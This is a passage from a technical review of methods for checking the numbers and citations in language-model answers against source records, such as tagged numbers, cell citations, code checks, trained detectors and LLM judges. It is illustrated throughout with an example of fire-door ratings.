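PCN guarantees that a number is marked as verified only if it passes the check. A number stays unverified if it has no tag, if its identifier doesn't exist, or if its value doesn't match. The display adds the mark, so the language model can't create one by typing a tick or the word "verified". Solatorio proves these properties from the definitions, but reports no figures for how often language models tag their numbers, saying only that early experiments were encouraging.

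### The right number from the wrong door

The tagged sentence about D-102 passes the check, and it is correct. But so does this one:

```
D-103 has a fire rating of <claim id="c2">30</claim> minutes.
```

The program looks up c2, finds 30 and marks the number as verified. All four rules compare only values, so none of them detects that c2 belongs to D-102. PCN's guarantee still holds because 30 matches a stored value, but the user sees a verified rating for a door that has none. SymGen has the same gap if the language model writes "D-103" beside a reference to D-102's rating.

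Some systems check only the value. *ScientistOne* (2026), a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them, links each number to a line in the experiment's log and tests whether the two agree within 5 per cent. Of 639 numbers, 627 passed. This is good evidence against copying errors, but a number taken from the wrong experiment would also pass.

Such errors are common in other fields. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) tested three AI agents on 540 questions about US company filings. They checked separately whether each number matched its source and whether it referred to the right entity, concept, period, unit and scope. Depending on the agent, 95 to 99 per cent of the numbers matched their source. Of the claims that failed any check, 67.5 to 81.8 per cent had a number that matched its source but failed the second check.

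When asked how many shares the Point72 group held in one company, GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which was the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645. Giving one storey's door count as the whole building's would be the same mistake. On questions about groups like this, fewer than half of the agents' numbers were for the right entity, although the test included only nine groups.

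The definition of this error includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Without those cases, the share falls to between 54 and 72 per cent. The automatic scorer also makes mistakes, but a financial analyst who reviewed a sample of failing claims found the error in 131 of 152.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A program that checked only whether a value appeared in the files accepted 87 to 95 per cent of these misplaced numbers.

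Closing the gap requires comparing the door and property in the sentence with those in the claim. A list of permitted names, one of the checks in *VERITYGATE* (2026), is not enough, because D-103 is a real door. The language model could state the door and property inside the tag:

```
<claim id="c2" door="D-103" property="FireRating">30</claim>
```

The program would then find that c2 belongs to D-102 and reject the number. But the language model could still write D-102 in the tag and D-103 in the sentence, so the program also has to check the visible text.

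A safer design takes the door's name and its rating from the same claim, so they can't come from different records. The language model selects c2, and the program writes "D-102: fire rating 30 minutes". The wording is less flexible, but that matters little for a list of door ratings. The language model can still write the explanation around these fixed statements, but someone has to check that text separately.

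For records without clear identifiers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues compare the words around a number with the labels on the stored values. Their program then repeats the test with slightly different numbers, and certifies the original only if its score is high enough and exceeds every substitute's. People could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified to the right source. The program certified only about 23 per cent of the numbers it assessed. It also skips whole numbers, so it would never check a fire rating of 30. Since doors have identifiers, comparing those directly is simpler and more reliable.

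### Numbers without tags

An unverified number may still be correct. Among the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program did not certify, people could trace 57 per cent to a source in one sample and 72 per cent in another. "Not checked" is therefore a more accurate label for such numbers than "wrong", and deleting them all would remove many good ones.

If the language model often omits its tags, users will see many unmarked numbers and may stop paying attention to the marks. A program can search the answer for digits outside tags, but it would have to ignore the digits in door names. The 60 in the user's fire rule would need its own claim with the user as the source.

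Calculated numbers need claims too. "Two of the four doors" may be correct even though no record contains the number two. PCN covers only stored values so far, and Solatorio leaves ratios and totals to later work. Until then, the database can do the counting and return the result as a claim, with the query that produced it.

This check does not cover statements without numbers. "The other three doors comply" contains nothing to tag, yet it is the most dangerous statement an answer about this corridor could contain. Checking it requires evidence for the whole statement, which citing table cells can provide.

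### Citing the cells behind an answer

Anvekar, Park and colleagues (2026), in *TRACEBACK*, start from a finished answer and look for the cells that support it. Suppose the question is "Which corridor doors have a stored rating below 60?" and the answer is "D-102". A language model takes five steps:

1. It picks the columns that matter, such as location and FireRating.
2. It writes conditions that select the relevant rows.
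3. It splits the question into smaller ones, such as "Which doors are in the corridor?" and "What are their ratings?"
4. It names the cells that answer each smaller question.
5. It links those cells to the words in the answer that they support.

Splitting the question helps find cells whose values don't appear in the answer. For example, an answer of "50 seconds" may be calculated from a start time and an end time.

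To test the system, the researchers built a benchmark of about 1,500 questions, for which people had linked each phrase of the answer to its cells. They used two measures:

precision = correct cells cited ÷ all cells cited

recall = correct cells cited ÷ all correct cells

The table gives TraceBack's scores with GPT-4o, followed in brackets by the best score among four other methods.

| Source of the tables | Precision | Recall |
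|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, table descriptions | 74.2% (42.7%) | 67.1% (53.8%) |
| Wikipedia, longer answers | 89.8% (56.5%) | 78.8% (46.2%) |
| Airlines' annual reports | 52.4% (32.0%) | 95.2% (97.1%) |

Almost half of the cited cells on the airline tables were unnecessary. When the researchers skipped the step that narrows down the table, precision rose to 86.3 per cent on these tables but fell on the two Wikipedia sets. The best set-up therefore depends on the tables, and a project would need to test different set-ups on its own tables.

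Narrowing the table can also remove evidence. If the answer is "Only D-102 has a stored rating below 60", the evidence includes the ratings of the other three doors, even the blank ones. A filter that keeps only ratings below 60 leaves D-102's row and discards the cells that justify "only". TraceBack also handles one table at a time, whereas building data usually spans several.

*RSAT* (Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy, 2026) instead trains small language models to cite table cells by row and column number at each step of their reasoning. In the first phase of training, the model learns the format from about 1,000 examples written by Claude Opus 4.5. In the second, it writes eight answers to each question, and a program rewards correct answers, citations to cells that exist, cited cells that support the step, and short lists of cells.

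A link that opens a real record is no evidence that the record supports the sentence. After the first phase, about 99 per cent of the citations were valid, but only in the sense that the cited cells were inside the table. A separate language model judged whether those cells supported each step and gave an average score of just 0.22 out of 1. The second phase raised this to 0.83. When the researchers removed the reward for support, one model's score fell from 0.97 to 0.03, although its answers remained just as well formatted.

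The score of 0.83 may be too high, because the same judge provided the reward during training and the score afterwards. No people checked the citations. The judge also received only the values of the cited cells, joined into one text. If a step cites D-103's name and D-102's rating, the judge receives "D-103 30", which seems to support "D-103 has a fire rating of 30". A program could catch this wrong-door error by requiring both cells to come from the same row.

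TraceBack successfully adds citations to finished answers, but when Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy asked small models to do the same, only 12.7 per cent of the outputs were in a usable format. The difference probably comes from TraceBack's stronger language model and smaller steps.

Answering a question and finding the evidence for the answer are separate abilities. *VITAB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) gave small open models the correct answer and asked which table cells supported it. With tables in JSON, the models could answer about 55 per cent of the questions on their own but cited the right cells less than 1 per cent of the time. With Markdown, they cited the right cells about 26 per cent of the time and found the right row far more often than the right column.

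The models in that test had to give spreadsheet positions such as B3. SymGen's references use field names and were almost always right, even with older language models. Nobody has compared the two on the same data, but for building records it makes sense to cite "D-102, FireRating" rather than a position. The name is also easier for a person to check.

### Real quotations that support too little

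A citation can be genuine and come from the right source but still support only part of the sentence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured this with 222 invented clinical questions and four medical guidelines. They told 14 language models to put an exact quotation from the guidelines after each claim. A program checked whether the quotation was in the cited section, and a language model judged whether it supported every part of the claim.

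| Language model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose but didn't mention 12 weeks. Most of the unsupported parts were additions like this. In other cases, the claim stated a recommendation more strongly than the quotation did or applied it to more patients.

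Most of these additions were supported by text that the model had received but not quoted. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model search the sections given to Claude Opus 5, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1 to 85.1 per cent. Explicitly asking for quotations that support every point helped most models, though a gap remained.

Two of the researchers also judged a sample of 70 cases and mostly agreed with the language model's verdicts. All the questions had answers in the guidelines, so the results could be worse where evidence is missing.

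Suppose an answer drawn from building records describes door D-102 as "a fire exit with a 30-minute rating" and links only to FireRating = 30. That link supports the rating, but the claim that the door is a fire exit needs a second link, to the property that records this. Splitting the sentence into two statements, each with its own source, makes a missing link easy to see.

An answer's argument can be wrong even when every value has a source. For example, an answer might recommend replacing every door except D-101 because only D-101 has a FireRating of 60. PCN would correctly mark the 60 as verified, even though the recommendation doesn't follow from it. Solatorio warns that users may read the mark as a guarantee of the whole answer. In the SymGen study, links made people more confident without helping them find more errors, which gives some reason for concern.

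The wording of the mark can reduce this risk. "Matches FireRating of D-102, revision C" describes exactly what the software compared, whereas "Verified" could refer to anything in the sentence. The recommendation should have no such mark, but it can list the rule and assumptions it depends on so the user can see which parts nobody has checked.

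## Checking claims before the user sees them

Software can check each claim in a draft answer, return the faulty ones to the language model and remove any that the model fails to fix. GROUND checks queries in much the same way, but the sentences also need checking. A correct query can still lead to a wrong sentence, and a mark beside a correct number does not stop a wrong sentence from appearing next to it.

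### Four checks on every claim

*VERITYGATE*, by the independent researcher Sachin Gupta, checks explanations of credit-card recommendations. A solver, which is a program that calculates the best option, picks one to three cards for a household's spending. A language model then explains the choice:

1. The solver returns its result as pieces of evidence, each with an identifier and a type. One piece might name the best card for dining, and another might give the spending at which a card's annual fee pays for itself.
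2. A program lists the names and numbers that appear in the evidence.
3. The language model receives the evidence and the lists, and writes a set of claims. For each claim it also fills in fields for the type of claim and for the evidence, names and numbers used.
4. Code applies four checks to those fields.
5. If any claims fail, the program returns up to ten error messages and the language model writes a new set. The program keeps whichever set has fewer failures.
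6. The user sees only the claims that pass.

| Check | Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Every identifier exists | The identifier is made up |
| Names | Every name is on the list | The claim compares a card with one that is not on the list |
| Numbers | Every number matches one on the list, character for character | "4" for a cashback rate that the evidence doesn't contain |
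| Claim type | The evidence is of the type that this kind of claim requires | A claim about a fee cites the best card for dining |

### Applying the fourth check to "replace D-102"

A project could require every claim that recommends replacing a door to cite both a stored fire rating and a fire requirement. In this invented notation, r2 is D-102's rating and q1 is the user's 60-minute rule:

```
{"text": "Replace D-102: its rating is 30 and the corridor needs 60.",
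 "type": "replacement",
 "evidence": ["r2", "q1"],
 "names": ["D-102"],
 "numbers": ["30", "60"]}
```

This claim passes. It would fail if it cited only r2, because a rating of 30 is a reason to replace a door only if a requirement calls for a higher one. "Replace D-103" would also fail, provided that the language model fills in the fields accurately, because D-103 has no rating to cite. A second rule could block "the other three doors comply" by requiring any claim that doors comply to cite a rating for each door.

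The four checks can still miss an answer that names the wrong door. For example, "Replace D-103" would pass if it cited r2 and q1. *LOOMSUM* (2026), a system for summarising long reports with tables, deals with a similar problem by scoring the link between a number and a statement separately, since the number and the statement can each be supported when the link is not. For doors, code can compare the identifiers and confirm that the rating is below the requirement.

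The language model also chooses the claim type. Two of the six types in VERITYGATE require no evidence, so a mislabelled claim can bypass the fourth check. Even the correct claim about D-102 cites nothing about upgrades or prices. Under stricter rules, this evidence would be enough for "D-102 falls short" but not for "replace".

*A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) applies the same principle to medical bills, which need support from both a billing rule and the patient's documentation. It has separate outcomes for a missing detail in the documentation and a missing rule. This distinction would be useful for the corridor, because the user would need to check the door if the result is "D-103 has no rating on record" but the fire strategy if it is "no fire requirement supplied".

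### Pass rates and useful claims

Gupta combined 50 invented spending profiles with three goals, three language models and two prompts, which gives 900 explanations. One prompt contained the full evidence, and the other contained only a summary with the chosen cards and the overall totals. Gupta ran all 900 without repair and again with one round of repair.

| Language model | Prompt | Claims that pass: no repair | Claims that pass: one repair | Passing claims per explanation: no repair | Passing claims per explanation: one repair |
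|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Full evidence | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Summary | 26.1% | 25.6% | 1.29 | 1.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Full evidence | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Summary | 21.6% | 22.0% | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full evidence | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15 | 6.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 43.2% | 41.6% | 2.36 | 2.21 |

GPT-4o-mini gave the user more passing claims per explanation with the full evidence (1.60) than with the summary (1.29), although a smaller share of its claims passed (19.7 per cent against 26.1). This is because it made more claims with the full evidence, about 8.1 per explanation against 4.9, estimated by dividing the passing claims by the pass rate. Pass rate alone doesn't measure usefulness, since a system that made only one safe claim would have a perfect pass rate and be of little use. Even with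 the full evidence and a repair, about a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's explanations had no passing claims, so a real product would need fallback text.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the same problem with repair. Its pass rate rose from 52.1 to 54.3 per cent, but the figures imply that, across its 150 explanations, passing claims fell from about 1,070 to 1,000 and failing claims from about 985 to 841. Much of the improvement therefore came from making fewer claims. A second repair made no clear difference.

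All 841 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's remaining failed claims broke a claim-type rule, as did at least 97 per cent of the other two models' failures. In a small rerun, 138 of 139 such claims cited the wrong type of evidence. One likely reason is that the original prompt didn't list which evidence each type of claim needs, so the language model could learn this only from the error messages. Adding the rules to the first prompt would be an easy improvement to test.

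### Why a rejected claim may be true

Gupta stresses that these results are rejection rates, so they do not show that 47.9 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's sentences were false before repair. The number check compares characters, so it rejected 2400.0 when the list contained 2400.00. Three people reviewed 25 claims without seeing the program's verdicts, and all three accepted four that it had rejected mainly because of formatting differences like this one. Comparing the values as numbers, as Proof-Carrying Numbers does, would avoid the problem.

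The program can also pass a claim that it should reject, because it checks only the fields that the language model fills in, not the sentence. One claim mentioned "general purchases", which was not a permitted name, but the model had left the name and number fields empty. The program had nothing to check and passed the claim, while all three reviewers rejected it. As with tagged numbers, a program also has to check the visible text.

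A majority of reviewers agreed with the program on only half of the claims in that sample, which left out claims that had failed the fourth check. In a separate review of 25 claims that the fourth check had rejected, the majority agreed with 22 of the rejections. That is encouraging, but the review included no accepted claims, so it doesn't measure how many bad claims the check lets through.

Gupta also didn't compare the system with a fixed template that turns evidence directly into sentences. For a list of doors and ratings, a template would be simpler and hard to improve on. Checks like these are more useful for explanations that don't fit a predefined template.

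### Repairing, rewriting and deleting

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared ways to handle unsupported claims in ordinary prose. They took 916 answers that a detector had flagged and split them into 7,926 claims. A language model estimated whether the source supported each one. The system then deleted the claims that scored too low, replaced them with text from the source, or had another language model rewrite them.

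In one case, an answer gave an arrest date and a possible prison term, but the source supported only the prison term. Deletion removed both details, while rewriting kept the supported one. Overall, deletion kept 64.3 per cent of the text and rewriting kept 80.1 per cent. Three language models were used to judge the results. By Llama 3.1 70B's ratings, the share of answers with unsupported content fell from 91.4 per cent to 65.3 per cent with deletion and 70.5 per cent with rewriting. Deletion removed the most unsupported content by all three models' ratings, but their estimates of how much remained varied widely, so the ranking is more reliable than any one model's percentages.

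The system also edited 83.5 per cent of the 176 flagged answers that people had marked as free of unsupported content, because its check was too sensitive. Only 40 per cent of the claims the check rejected overlapped with anything people had marked as unsupported. Some replacements also made no sense. For example, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a sentence about its menu, which the study's measure still counted as retained text.

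Deleting unsupported claims is particularly risky in answers about the corridor. Suppose a draft recommends replacing D-102 and adds that D-103 has no rating on record. If the check finds no evidence for the second statement and deletes it, the user could conclude that D-103 is fine. A statement that a rating is missing therefore needs its own evidence, such as a record of the search that found none. After any deletion, a program should also confirm that the answer still covers all four doors.

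The content of the error message affects whether a repair works. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a Qwen language model corrected all 33 of its unsupported claims when it received evidence against them, and none when the reply contained no information. "Rejected" is therefore a poor message. A better one is "r2 is D-102's rating, and D-103 has no rating on record", which includes the evidence against the claim.

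### Three ways to check a claim

A system can check claims with code, a detector or a judge. A detector is usually a small language model trained on labelled examples, and a judge is a general language model that follows a prompt.

| Method | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Made-up doors, wrong values, missing evidence | Anything that no rule covers or that the fields leave out |
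| Trained detector | Unsupported phrases in free text, misread or omitted table values | Errors unlike those in its training examples |
| Language-model judge | Overstated conclusions and other errors of meaning | Plausible errors, especially in structured data |

Code is fast and gives the same verdict every time. VERITYGATE typically checks 14 claims in about nine millionths of a second. Code can also test whether figures agree with one another. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company FlowX.AI, describes checks that an invoice's items add up to its total and that its date comes before the due date. A similar check for a building project could test whether room areas add up to the total for a storey.

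The weakness of checking claims with code is that the code must first extract each claim from its sentence. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compared a code check with three other methods and found that only the code could supply the correct value. However, the code caught just 31 per cent of errors about one property, formation energy, while asking the language model eight times and looking for disagreement caught 67 per cent. Having a language model write a new test for each claim, as Eida and colleagues did, is more flexible, but the test may be wrong.

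### Trained detectors

Studies of detectors usually report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are real errors) with recall (the share of real errors that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter detector that gives a yes-or-no verdict on a claim and an explanation. A larger language model first judged claims with known labels and explained its verdicts. For training, the researchers kept a varied set of examples with correct verdicts and helpful explanations. They then rewarded the detector for correct verdicts and for explanations that led an untrained language model to the correct verdict.

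Across 12 test sets, FaithLens averaged 86.4 and GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1 on a 100-point version of F1 that counts supported and unsupported claims equally. The scores are nearly tied, but checking 1,200 claims cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. The tests covered tasks such as summaries, dialogue and answers from retrieved documents, so they are weak evidence of how well FaithLens would check a claim against door records in JSON.

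Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, trained a smaller detector on material closer to a database, including program code and the output of software tools. They started with correct answers and had a language model insert small errors, such as a wrong count or version number, so they knew exactly where each error was. On answers about tool output, their detector scored 0.719 for marking the right characters, while the general language model gpt-oss-120b, used as a judge, scored 0.331. The training and test errors came from the same process, which gave the detector an advantage it might lose on real mistakes.

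Their results also show why an F1 score needs a baseline. MiniCheck, a detector built to check claims against documents, scored 0.67 on answers about code. It caught every faulty answer, but only half of the answers it flagged were faulty. Since about half of the answers contained an error, flagging every answer would have produced the same score.

Code that checks declared claims can't detect an omission, because a door that the answer leaves out has no fields to check. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, trained a detector that reads the whole table and looks for omitted rows as well as wrong values. It averaged an F1 of 78.2 per cent, up from 69.5 before training. The test labels came from another language model, so they may contain mistakes even though that model had the correct answers.

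The researchers also used the detector to repair responses. A language model rewrote each part of its response until the detector accepted it or eight attempts had failed. On one set of table questions, this reduced the share of a weak model's responses with such errors from 46.9 to 32.5 per cent and raised its accuracy from 54.8 to 61.7 per cent. A stronger model's accuracy rose only from 77.5 to 78.5 per cent.

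Detectors generally do worse on naturally occurring errors than on artificial ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), five detection methods all scored above 0.8 on HaluEval, an older test with artificial errors, but none exceeded 0.7 on tests with naturally occurring errors. On one of these tests, scores were 0.09 to 0.23 lower when the context was longer than 5,000 characters. JSON data for a few dozen doors could easily exceed that length.

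### Language-model judges

Gupta also had GPT-4o choose the more useful of two explanations, one containing only verified claims and the other written from the summary without checks. It judged 150 pairs in both orders and chose the first explanation in 83 per cent of the 300 calls. In 66 per cent of the pairs, swapping the order changed its choice. When it was consistent, it usually preferred the unchecked explanation. The results show that an explanation can seem useful without being verified. They don't measure how well GPT-4o would check claims against records, because it didn't receive the evidence.

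Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured this position bias in 21 judges:

position bias = |share of choices for the first answer − 0.5|

Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. GPT-4o's bias was 0.045, far below the 0.33 implied by Gupta's 83 per cent. The direction of the bias can also change. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), but in *BayesJudge* (2026) it favoured the second in 273 of 329 cases where the order affected its choice. A published bias score therefore doesn't reliably predict how a judge will behave on a new task.

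Asking a judge to choose between two answers in both orders reveals position bias. Repeating the question in the same order doesn't reveal it, because the judge can make the same biased choice every time. Qwen 3 8B was both the most consistent and the most biased judge that Norman and colleagues tested. A system can avoid position bias by having the judge compare one claim with the records instead of choosing between two answers.

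That still leaves the question of how often the judge is right. Simple agreement with people can mislead when most claims are sound. If 90 of 100 claims are supported, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90 per cent of the time without catching a single error. Norman and colleagues recommend Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

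A judge that accepts everything scores 0. On a test with objectively correct answers, the 21 judges scored from 0.27 to 0.88, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The researchers turned off built-in reasoning in the models that had it, so those models might do better in normal use.

Judges that check single claims have other weaknesses. Yang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could overlook errors in table values because the response seemed convincing. They solved this by including the correct answer in the prompt, which a system answering a new question can't do. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), most of the claims that one judge marked false differed from the data only by minor rounding, so a judge can be as strict about numbers as code that compares characters.

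The choice of checker can also affect the result more than the system being tested. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) checked 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search. MiniCheck flagged 28.8 per cent as unsupported and a language-model judge flagged 11.0 per cent, but both flagged only 8.7 per cent. Without human review of the disagreements, it is unclear which rate is more accurate.

### Combining the checks

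Răduță and colleagues argue that the share of errors that gets past several layers of checks is the product of their miss rates. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of errors, only 1 per cent would get past both. This holds only if the checks miss errors independently. Two language models may well accept the same plausible but false sentence, in which case the second adds little. Code and a language model are more likely to have different weaknesses.

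Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested a program and a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, as checkers of numbers in research papers. When both accepted a number, people could trace it to the right source in 51 of 52 cases. When only the language model accepted it, they could do so in 80 per cent of cases. The researchers recommend letting the program approve what it can and using the language model to sort the rest for human review, rather than make the final decision.

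*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes software that checks claims in a similar order. It rejects a claim without a usable source reference, applies a mechanical check where one exists, and passes only the remaining claims to a language-model checker. For the corridor, code can confirm D-102's rating, the 60-minute rule and the comparison between them. The language-model checker can then look for wording that goes beyond those facts, such as a claim that replacement is the only option, and a person can review anything the two checks don't settle.
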